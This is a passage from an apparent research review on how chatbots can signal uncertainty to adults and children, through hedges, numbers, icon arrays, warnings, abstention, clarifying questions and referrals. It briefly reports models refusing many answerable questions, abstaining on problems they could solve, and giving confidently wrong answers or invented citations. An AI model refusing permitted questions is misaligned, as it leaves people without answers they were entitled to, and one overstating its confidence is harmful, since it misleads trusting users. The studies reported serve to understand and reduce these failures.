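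Writers can keep the hedge and add a number. Budescu and his colleagues tested this in a multinational study of the climate panel's terms. One group read eight sentences from the panel's reports with the official key. Another read the same sentences with the range printed in the text, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Budescu, the printed ranges brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart. They also made interpretations more consistent across languages, which is useful for a chatbot that answers in many languages.

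Fordham University reported that the gains were largest for the most extreme terms, where printing the ranges roughly doubled the share of readings that agreed with the key. That share rose from about 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". Most estimates still fell outside the range, even though it was printed in the sentence. Some people probably skipped the brackets, and others may have given their own view of the climate instead of the authors'.

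Budescu recommends printing a range with every hedge and letting authors narrow it when they know more. "Likely" might then come with 60% to 85% in one sentence and 65% to 75% in another. A chatbot could do the same, but a child who hasn't learned percentages would be no better off than with the hedge alone.

An exact number also does more harm than a hedge when it is wrong. Suppose a model uses "very likely" for a 90% chance, but only 70% of those answers are right. Many readers take the phrase to mean about 70%, so they happen to trust the answers the right amount. If the model writes "90%" instead, those readers will trust the answers too much.

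### Does a number cost the speaker trust?

Experts often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the audience's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some people read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

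The verbal statement lowered trust in the figure by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. The range lowered it by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which could be due to chance. Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, and the drop was slight. A second experiment confirmed the result for trust in the figure, but in that experiment neither format reduced trust in the source.

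The range in this case extended less than 5% either side of the estimate, so people who lost a lot of trust on reading "somewhat higher or lower" had probably imagined a much larger error. Trusting a figure less because it is uncertain can be sensible, but giving the range in numbers limits how much doubt readers can read into it.

In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed the wording to "slightly higher or lower" or "a lot higher or lower". None of this reliably changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. People noticed that there was some uncertainty but hardly registered how much. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide, but that can't explain why "a lot" made so little difference. This is a serious weakness, because a chatbot's confidence signal helps only if people treat 60%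 differently from 90%.

Numerical ranges seem to reduce trust only slightly in other settings too. The same paper reports further experiments, including one with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, and concludes that stating uncertainty in numbers has only a minor effect on trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures. A range may have made the figure seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

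These averages hide differences between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of such research, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. It also describes small focus groups that discussed a graph of how far screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. An interval around the estimate confused women in the less-educated groups and made them trust the information less, whereas women in the more-educated groups mostly accepted it. Ranges may therefore cause confusion and distrust mainly among people who already find numbers hard.

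### Seven out of ten of what?

People who are comfortable with percentages can still disagree about what a chatbot's percentage measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29, three of them under 18. Some took a confidence of 85% to mean the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One 23-year-old took high confidence to mean the system had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

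A frequency can remove some of this confusion by making clear what is being counted. "Of 10 answers like this one, 7 are right" is hard to misread as meaning that 70% of this answer is right, or that the answer is 70% faithful to its source. But it doesn't specify which answers count as "like this one".

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared frequencies with percentages. They asked 50 people, mostly young and well educated, to judge 15 photographs of skin marks as harmless or cancerous. After each judgement, participants saw an AI system's verdict and judged again. One group saw no confidence signal, one saw the model's raw confidence as a percentage, one saw a percentage corrected to match the model's accuracy, and one saw the corrected confidence as a frequency. For one photograph, instead of "AI Confidence: 72", the frequency group read that, in 100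 similar cases, the AI would call 72 harmless and be right in 51 of those.

When people disagreed with the AI, those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when it was more confident, as a designer would hope, even though the sentence presenting the frequency was rather hard to read. People who saw percentages switched about equally often whatever the percentage was.

However, frequencies didn't reduce overreliance. People who initially disagreed with a wrong AI verdict switched to it in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and in 8 of 18 with no confidence signal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overreliance was partly due to the AI's high confidence in wrong verdicts. It made only three mistakes, and its raw confidence was 94% on one and 82% on another. Its highest-confidence mistake was classifying a cancer as harmless, although 86% of participants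 had initially recognised the cancer. A clearer format makes people follow the confidence signal more closely, which doesn't help when the AI is confident in a wrong answer.

Frequencies have a clearer advantage when a person has to combine several numbers. Interpreting a hedge properly requires this, because its meaning depends on how often the source is wrong, how often it hedges its wrong answers and how often it hedges its right ones. Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Children can solve Bayesian problems*, gave Chinese pupils puzzles with the same structure. In one village, 10 of 100 people tell lies. Of the 10 liars, 8 have red noses, and so do 9 of the 90 honest people. How many of the red-nosed people lie? The answer is 8 out of 17. If the liars are wrong answers and the red noses are hedges, the same calculation gives the chance that a hedged answer is wrong.

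Counts like these, which all come from one starting group, are called natural frequencies. In the percentage version of the same puzzle, 10% of people lie, and 80% of liars and 10% of honest people have red noses. None of the pupils solved any puzzles that used percentages. With natural frequencies, fourth graders (aged about 9 or 10) solved 19% of them in the first study, fifth graders 39% and sixth graders 53%. But even with natural frequencies, a third of the sixth graders (aged about 12) couldn't solve any.

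### Dots, icons and bars

An icon array shows a frequency as a picture, such as a grid of 100 figures with 7 coloured in. The reader can count the coloured figures or see how much of the grid they fill, and the whole group stays in view.

The evidence for icon arrays comes mostly from medicine. In *Using icon arrays to communicate medical risks* (2009), Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer told students and older adults how much a treatment reduced a risk. Adding icon arrays to the numbers improved understanding both among people with low numeracy and among people with high numeracy. Pictures don't help everyone with low numeracy equally, though, because people have to learn to read them. In *Who profits from visual aids* (2010), Garcia-Retamero and Galesic found that the greatest benefit went to people who were poor with numbers but fairly good at reading graphs.

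Icon arrays also let younger children solve puzzles like the red-nose one. The child only has to work out what to count and then count it. In *Do children have Bayesian intuitions?*, Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021) found that with icon arrays, second graders, aged about seven or eight, solved 22% to 32% of such problems, and fourth graders 50% to 60%. Children with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty in learning arithmetic, solved about half.

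Counting can also mislead children. *Development of proportional reasoning* (Boyer, Levine and Huttenlocher, 2008) reports that children can compare proportions of continuous amounts by about age six, but have trouble with the same problems in separate units until they are 10 to 12. Younger children tend to count the units of interest and forget the total, so 4 coloured dots out of 10 may look like a larger proportion than 3 out of 5. A chatbot for six-year-olds might therefore do better with an undivided, partly filled bar than with rows of dots. If it uses dots, it should always show the same total.

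A dot plot shows a range of possible outcomes. A bus app might place 20 dots along a timeline, each marking an equally likely arrival time. If 3 dots fall before 8:10, someone who reaches the stop at 8:10 has a 3 in 20 chance of having missed the bus. In *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Kay, Kola and colleagues found that people's estimates were slightly more consistent with dots than with a smooth curve. Dot plots suit uncertain quantities, such as a date or a dose. They are less useful for yes-or-no questions like "Is this mushroom safe?", where an icon array or a bar would work.

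None of this shows that children or people with low numeracy would use an icon array to judge whether a chatbot's answer is reliable. Solving a puzzle when an experimenter asks for the answer is easier than noticing an icon array under a homework answer and deciding to check that answer in a book.

### Colours and scores on AI answers

Tests on chatbot answers have been less encouraging than the medical research. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some groups saw the answer with a high or low confidence label, a speech bubble giving the same information, or a figure of 85% or 30%. Other groups saw sources alone, sources with wording that suggested high or low confidence, or no signal at all.

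People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. That gap is tiny for signals as far apart as 85% and 30%. However, each person saw only one answer, so someone who saw "30%" had no "85%" to compare it with. Regular users would see both and might learn to tell them apart. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected their trust.

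A single score also can't show which parts of an answer are more doubtful, though a chatbot's confidence may vary from one fact to the next. In an experiment with hard medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing where an answer was uncertain. Every group saw the same text, generated by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

One group saw a bar that showed the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. A fourth group saw no signal. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding between yes and no.

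| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram with a score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. This may be because most words in a fluent sentence have a high probability, so a mostly unshaded answer looks as if it has been checked. But word probabilities also depend on the phrasing, so a false sentence in predictable words can go unshaded. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

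The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no signal, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking, which would mean they were relying on the model's assessment of its own answers.

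Less checking didn't noticeably harm accuracy, which was similar in all four groups. The questions were so hard that looking things up often didn't help. One participant who had checked carefully and felt very confident got half of the answers right. A display that discourages searching could harm accuracy more on easier questions, where a search would find the answer.

The bar and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers. That could help overconfident people, but it didn't lead these participants to reject more of the wrong advice.

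The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because the displays differed both in appearance and in how the model's uncertainty was calculated. The researchers acknowledge that the scores were often overconfident, and better ones might have helped more. Nearly all the participants had a university degree, and the researchers required some familiarity with data analysis. A display that such people find distracting is unlikely to suit a weak reader or a ten-year-old.

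Shading has also had the opposite effect. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. When ordinary advice differed from their first answer, they switched to it 66% of the time if it was right and 56% if it was wrong. When red shading marked the uncertain words, the figures fell to 52% and 38%. The gap widened only from 10 points to 14, which could be chance, so people had mainly become warier of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

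The two experiments used similar shading, yet people became more accepting in one and less accepting in the other. Participants in the LSAT experiment had already chosen an answer and may have taken the red marks as a reason to keep it, while those with the medical questions had no earlier answer to defend.

### "AI can make mistakes"

A standing warning is a fixed notice that applies to every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It takes no computing and can't be miscalibrated, but like a blanket hedge, it can't show which answers to doubt.

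Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If it hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, it will hedge 5 of the wrong answers and about 9 of the right ones. So 5 of the 14 hedged answers (36%) are wrong, compared with 15 of the 86 unhedged answers (17%). A standing warning appears with all 100 answers, so an answer with the warning still has a 20% chance of being wrong.

The notice can still correct a false belief about the system as a whole. It might be new information to the Italian pupils who thought voice assistants are always right. It would be less useful to the many participants in the medical experiment who checked answers without any signal, because they had already caught chatbots making mistakes.

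A notice can also prompt people to think again. Bo and colleagues gave one group advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it. On the LSAT questions, this group switched to the advised answer 71% of the time when it was right and 44% when it was wrong. That gap of 27 points compares with 10 for ordinary advice. Of the three methods the researchers tested, only the reminder produced a statistically significant improvement on their main measure.

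This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because the readers, not the notice, separated right advice from wrong, presumably by going back over the argument. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a second look can reveal the error. The notice didn't reliably improve the same people's estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, where a second look doesn't reveal how many are hidden in the middle.

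The benefit on the LSAT questions is modest and could fade. Each person answered only two, and the reminder didn't significantly raise the share of correct final answers. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every day.

Children who get such a notice may not know where else to check. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils solved pairs of equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. A pop-up message appeared three times. For some pupils, it said that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. For the others, it only asked them to read his messages carefully, so any difference between the groups should come from the mention of mistakes.

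Pupils who had read that Maddox could make mistakes asked for more hints, an average of 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups didn't differ reliably in error rate or time per step. The researchers suggest that the pupils who read the warning may have doubted a hint and wanted it clarified, or become more aware of their own uncertainty. Either way, they took their doubts back to Maddox, who was the only help on the screen. A pupil who can't solve the equations would find it hard to judge his hints.

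The experiment couldn't test the most important question, whether the warning helped pupils catch a wrong hint, because Maddox's hints were written in advance and were all correct. Cancelled classes also kept many pupils from taking the final test, and the paper doesn't report whether the warning affected learning.

Some adults even find a warning reassuring. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs of advice, with a disclaimer in various positions or none. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. A few such comments can't show how common this reaction is. The ratings are also inconclusive. The disclaimer's position made no reliable difference to how much people said it had influenced them, but they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

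Other research suggests that the content of a notice matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. The warning "can make mistakes" doesn't give an error rate, so it applies equally to a system that errs once a year and one that errs every fifth time. A newcomer told that about 2 in 10 answers to medical questions are wrong would know how much checking to do, but not which answers to check first.

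## Which designs do not depend on the listener's reading of a hedge?

Hedges, numbers and notices work only if the reader notices them and acts on them. A chatbot can instead act on the uncertainty itself. If its software estimates only a 60% chance that an answer is right, the chatbot can withhold the answer, ask what the question meant, send a child to a teacher, or wait until the child has tried the question. Withholding the answer keeps a six-year-old who doesn't understand "probably" from believing it.

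### When silence is better than an answer

Abstention means withholding an answer and saying so. Consider a listener who believes everything and looks nothing up. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to this listener, a wrong one costs *L*, and no answer is worth 0. The threshold is then the same as for a test that penalises wrong answers, with harm to the listener in place of lost points. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the system should:

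*answer only if p > L ÷ (1 + L)*

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might when a child asks whether a berry is safe to eat, the threshold is 99%. Kalai and colleagues suggest that test penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

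In an invented case, *p* is 0.6 and *L* is 4. A believed answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0 on average, so abstaining, at 0, is better. A hedge might do better still if it makes people check. Suppose that everyone who checks finds the truth, which is worth 0.8 after subtracting the effort. If a share *c* of listeners check and the rest believe the answer, then:

*average value of hedging = 0.8c − 1.0 × (1 − c)*

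This is positive only if *c* exceeds 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 56%. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge.

Some listeners will also look for the answer elsewhere after an abstention. If half of listeners do, abstaining is worth 0.4, and the hedge is better only if more than 78% of listeners check. The table extends the example to answers that are more likely to be right.

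| What the system does | Answer is 60% likely to be right | 90% likely | 98% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer, and everyone believes it | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hedges, and 30% of listeners check | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Hedges, and 70% of listeners check | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Abstains, and half of listeners look it up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Makes everyone check | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

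Abstaining works well when an answer is doubtful. When an answer is 90% likely to be correct, a hedge is better than either a plain answer or an abstention, even if few people check. Above 96%, a plain answer is best because the effort of checking outweighs the harm from rare mistakes.

The rule works only if the system's estimate of *p* is good. A model that gives an answer an 85% chance of being right when the real chance is 60% will give the answer and do harm. With *L* at 4, withholding GPT-5's answer whenever two attempts disagree, as Kalai and colleagues did, raises the average value per question from −1.27 to −0.14. This prevents most of the harm, but a listener who believes everything would still be slightly better off with no answers.

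Models also abstain at the wrong times. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did badly on questions that have no answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found the opposite fault. When the researchers added "Unknown" as an option, models abstained on problems they could solve.

Newer training methods are meant to let the user set the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one that teaches a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues did not make models behave differently at different targets. If the new method works reliably, a school could set the target at 80% for geography homework and 99% for questions about medicines.

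### What adults make of an abstention

People don't like being refused an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 American adults rate 18 chatbot replies to questions the researchers had chosen. Some people saw nine true answers and nine false ones. For others, two or four of the replies said that the system was unable to answer, with or without a reason.

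People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with abstentions. False answers fell in between, although people rated them as less accurate than true ones. Unexplained abstentions scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 among people who saw two abstentions. Among those who saw four, the score rose only to 1.4, a change that could be due to chance.

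Occasional abstentions lowered overall satisfaction only slightly. People who saw two explained abstentions gave the 18 replies an average satisfaction rating of 3.21, compared with 3.38 for people who saw none. But a company that trained its model on ratings like these would teach it that a false answer is better than no answer. The ratings also don't reflect the harm a false answer can do, because the participants didn't need the information.

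Nahar and colleagues found no sign that abstaining from some questions makes a system more credible when it does answer. People rated the answers of an abstaining system as no more accurate than those of one that always answered. They were right to see no difference, because the researchers had spread the abstentions evenly across questions, so half of the remaining answers were still false. The result might be different if the system abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

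People can also misread a system's refusal to answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld the predictions most likely to mislead clinicians. This undid part of the damage that wrong predictions had done to their treatment decisions. But when clinicians knew that the system had abstained, they made more false negative errors, missing something that was there. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. A parent who asks whether a rash is serious could likewise take "I can't answer that" to mean that it isn't.

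The wording of the abstention therefore matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) compared several messages in a task using wildlife conservation data. People's judgements improved most clearly when they were told that the system was leaving the decision to them and were not shown its guess. This is a reason to avoid mixed messages such as "I don't know, but it might be Canberra", because a trusting listener may believe the guess.

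Abstentions also affect how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they chose an option, saw a message from an AI system and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

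Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, 38% switched after constant advice and 53% after occasional abstentions. Among the rest, the figures were 73% and 68%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who feel expert find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement, and that the abstentions gave them a rest. Another explanation is that those who saw abstentions had met less disagreement, because the group given constant advice was often told to change a good choice when they saw only "No advice available".

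This experiment can't show whether abstentions help people reject bad advice, because all of its advice was sound. Switching to the system's recommendation didn't always improve a decision, since each decision had two good options and the system often recommended the one the person hadn't chosen. But the experiment suggests that abstentions won't drive away confident users, and that they do the least to make beginners, who need protection most, more willing to listen.

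### What children make of "I don't know"

Children seem to forgive an admission of ignorance more easily than a mistake. In a 2017 experiment by Tamar Kushnir and Melissa Koenig, four-year-olds went on learning from an adult who couldn't name a ball but not from one who misnamed it. This favours a chatbot that says "I don't know" instead of guessing, since the child may then still trust its next answer.

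But each child in that experiment had only one adult to learn from. Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig (2019), in *Preschoolers' Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, showed videos of two women to 41 children aged three and a half to nearly five. One woman said that she didn't know what a ball, a cup and a shoe were called. The other only exchanged greetings, so the children learned nothing about her knowledge. The women then gave different names for some new objects and different uses for others.

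Children accepted the names the ignorant woman suggested 32% of the time and the uses she suggested 51% of the time. Her ignorance of names counted against her only when she offered more names. Children were no less likely to share stickers with her, to believe her about where a toy was hidden, or to say that she knew more than the other woman. When they rejected her names, they said they weren't sure or made up a name about as often as they chose the other woman's. Varhol and colleagues conclude that preschoolers neither dismiss a person who admits ignorance nor admire her for it.

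Children judge a speaker who admits ignorance more harshly when the alternative is someone who knows. In an earlier study of 119 preschoolers, *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris found that children preferred an accurate speaker to one who professed ignorance. A chatbot that abstains therefore risks little trust when children have no other source, but it may lose them to a sibling or a rival chatbot that always has an answer.

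That limits what frequent abstentions can achieve. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of a large Llama 3.1 model that gave false answers least often when it did answer, but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. The children in these studies heard "I don't know" about three times, but a child who hears it on every other question may stop asking, or may switch to a chatbot that abstains less often. If the second chatbot is also right 60% of the time and the child believes it, the child is as likely to end up with a wrong answer as if the first chatbot had answered.

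It is also stranger not to know about a ball than not to know the population of a small town. Children might be more forgiving when the question is hard, or less forgiving if they think a machine can look everything up. A chatbot could be clearer by saying "I don't know" when it lacks the answer and something different when a rule forbids it to reply. "I'm unable to answer that" could mean either, and a child may conclude that the question was naughty.

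### Asking a question back

Sometimes the system is unsure only because the question is unclear. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks how much a car's boot holds without saying whether the rear seats are up or folded. A hedged guess such as "probably 900 litres" would be a poor reply, because the system could remove the doubt by asking about the seats.

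The difficulty is recognising this kind of doubt. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's, about car specifications and delivery times, and compared the probabilities it gave to different answers. When the question was ambiguous, the probabilities often had two peaks, one for each meaning. When the car didn't exist, the model spread low probabilities over many answers. For a delivery time, which varies with traffic, the probabilities clustered around a plausible range. A model should respond to the first pattern by asking what the user meant, to the second by declining to answer, and to the third by giving a range such as "20 to 45 minutes".

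A clarifying question doesn't require the listener to interpret a probability, but the listener has to be able to answer it. A child doing a worksheet may not know whether the seats are folded, and will guess or give up. If the two meanings are equally likely and the child picks at random, the final answer has a 50% chance of being right, the same as if the system had guessed. A second-language reader may also misunderstand the question. Showing these listeners both answers, with a picture of each case, may help. Too many questions would annoy people, so a system should ask only when the meanings lead to different answers.

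Current models don't always ask when they should. The five that Sadi and colleagues tested answered about two-thirds of the questions that lacked a key detail.

### Sending the child to someone else

A referral is an abstention with a next step, such as "I don't know. Ask your teacher, or look at page 42 of your science book." In the arithmetic above, its value depends on how many listeners follow it. If each person who finds the answer counts for 0.8, a referral is worth 0.72 if 90% of listeners follow it and 0.4 if half do.

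Some evidence suggests that adults prefer this kind of abstention. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief refusals with no further information especially frustrating and responded better to refusals that included an explanation or redirected them. That research measured people's opinions and not whether they followed the advice.

Telling a child to "ask a grown-up" is useless if the child turned to the chatbot because no grown-up was free. In conversations described in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, nine- and ten-year-olds imagined using AI as an adviser when adults are unavailable. Even an available adult may not know the answer, or may ask the same chatbot.

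Referring the child to a named source avoids some of these problems, especially if the child already has it. A link to the right page of their textbook would have given the Tokyo pupils an alternative to asking their cartoon tutor again. But the system shouldn't make up the source as it writes, since invented citations were among the errors that students most often reported in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026). A school could avoid this by restricting referrals to a fixed list of books and websites.

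### Answering or checking first

A system can also require the child to attempt a question before seeing its answer, so that the child has something to compare the answer with, or to check the answer before relying on it.

A first attempt helps most when the child knows something about the subject. A child who has worked out that 7 × 8 is 56 will notice if a chatbot says 54, but guessing the capital of Kiribati won't help a child who has never heard of the country catch a wrong answer. People who commit to an answer may also defend it against good advice. The self-rated experts in the financial experiment answered first, and with constant advice they switched to the system's sound recommendation only 38% of the time, though their own choice was sometimes equally good.

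Following the usual advice on checking AI answers takes a lot of time. A tip sheet for parents from Brookings (2026), an American research institute, recommends that children confirm AI information with at least three other reliable sources before using it. Brookings offers this as advice, not as an experimental result. A child who asked ten questions for a homework project would have to consult sources at least thirty times, which is more work than reading about the topic in a book. A system could ask for a check only when its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold, such as the 96% in the invented case, but this would target errors only as well as the model's confidence predicts them.

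People must also know what to check and how. The study of students' experiences cites a test in which medical trainees detected false AI statements with only 55% accuracy, and 44% with complex clinical material. If even trainees do this badly, a checkbox labelled "I have checked this answer" will mostly record that somebody clicked it. It would be better to require evidence, such as the sentence in the textbook that gives the answer.

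Children learn to choose suitable checks at about the age when they start school. In research summarised by the Society for Research in Child Development, children heard an adult make surprising claims, some about a rock and others comparing a rock with a sponge. Six- and seven-year-olds were more likely than younger children to suggest a check that fitted the claim, such as touching the rock to test a claim about it, or touching both objects to test a comparison. Most claims from a chatbot, such as the name of a country's capital, are harder to check because a child can't test them by touching something.

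Software can point to what needs checking without giving a verdict. KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* describes a tool that attaches prompts based on common patterns of AI error to individual sentences and leaves users to decide whether each one is true. The tool would suit a confident reader better than a child who still reads slowly.

### Showing children the mistakes

People can learn how much to trust a source without understanding its hedges if they find out which of its answers were wrong, as school-age children did in the word game by Flanagan and colleagues. Ordinary chatbots can't provide this feedback, because a system that could detect its wrong answers would not have given them. A teacher can provide it by using questions with known answers.

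*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes software that lets young children design a toy character and then talk to it. Instructors can make the toy give false answers, and in one lesson the children checked what it said against their reading material. The tool that Ozturk and colleagues gave older pupils also planted false answers. But the designers choose how often the planted errors occur, so a child who catches five false answers out of ten learns that the toy can be wrong, but not how often a real chatbot is wrong.

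The game AI Puzzlers, described in *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses a model's own mistakes. In each puzzle, the player studies pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the tallest bar turns blue and the shortest turns red. The child solves the puzzle first, then asks GPT-4o to solve it and explain its answer, and can then give the model hints. The game has 12 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. A separate group of 106 schoolchildren tried them and rated their difficulty 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

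The researchers watched 21 children aged 6 to 11 use the game in two design sessions. (The lead researcher's article for the Cooney Center gives the ages as 6 to 12.) Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw when the model's grid was wrong. They laughed, asked it to explain, and found that the explanation often didn't match the grid. Many of their hints also failed, which led them to discuss how the model differed from a person.

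This works because the mistakes on the coloured grids are visible and the child already has the answer, so it may not prepare children for mistakes in text. Dangol and colleagues cite research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars easily caught ChatGPT's errors on those subjects, while children new to a subject tended to trust it too much. They also retell a news story about eighth graders who wrote down, apparently without question, that the prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts.

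Lessons built on one model's failures also go out of date. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one that solves the puzzles would leave children with few mistakes to find, or even convince them that it is always right. The same could happen to the exercise in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), which is to ask a chatbot to draw a map of the world.

### Does the child detect more errors or only feel wiser?

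Programmes like these can increase children's self-reported understanding of AI, their factual knowledge of it, or the number of false answers they catch. Only the last would directly reduce overreliance, and judging it also requires knowing how often children flag true answers as wrong. Suppose a class flags 4 of 10 false answers and 1 of 10 true ones before a lesson, then 8 of 10 false answers and 5 of 10 true ones afterwards. The class catches twice as many false answers, but the difference between the two rates is still 3 out of 10, so the children have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false.

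In a study that Xiaoyi Tian and colleagues presented in 2026, children built chatbots to learn to spot false answers. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary, some learners had tools such as confidence indicators and a fact-checking feature, while a comparison group relied more on intuition and outside searches. One learner built a "Dino Bot" that claimed a Velociraptor had exactly 2,734 feathers, then changed the bot's rules to prevent such inventions.

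Both groups gained knowledge about AI, so that gain can't be credited to the extra tools. The summary also reports that the group with the tools rated itself more confident about designing a trustworthy chatbot. It says that this group became better at detecting errors, but gives no usable figures for the size of the gain. A learner who catches mistakes with a fact-checking button may miss them in a chatbot that has no such button. The observations from AI Puzzlers go further than a self-rating because they show that children noticed errors during the game, but they don't show that the children noticed more errors afterwards.

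Researchers can test directly whether children detect errors. In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, an ongoing UROP Symposium student project with 7- to 14-year-olds, older children were better at noticing which speaker had made a mistake. The mistakes were grammatical, though, so the result may reflect reading skill more than judgement about facts. Researchers could use false statements instead, and test children before a lesson and again a month later with a different chatbot, to see whether the lesson had taught a lasting skill.

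### Fitting the message to the listener

No single design suits everyone. An adult with a search engine can use a hedged answer, but a four-year-old is probably better off with "I don't know, let's ask Dad". A system that knew who was asking could choose between these answers. To use the arithmetic above, it would need to know how much a wrong answer would harm the listener and how likely the listener is to check.

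Age is only a rough guide to either. A twelve-year-old with an open textbook may check more than a parent in a hurry. A user's age is also hard to determine, since children can enter a false date of birth and families share tablets. Software that guessed age from spelling and vocabulary could easily mistake an adult writing in a second language for a child and withhold answers the adult could have used.

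A listener's skill is no easier to establish by asking them. In the financial experiment, the experts were people who rated themselves highly. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging a model's answers on it. A system that gave hedged answers to self-declared experts and abstained for everyone else would leave overconfident people unprotected.

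Behaviour is a more direct measure. A homework helper could record whether a pupil opens the sources it offers, or occasionally give a false answer in a practice session and see whether the pupil objects. It could then hedge with pupils who check, and decline to answer the others or refer them elsewhere. This requires monitoring children closely, and a pupil who checks in mathematics may not do so in history. A teacher or parent could instead choose a setting for the child, which is simpler and more open but depends on how well that adult understands the choice.

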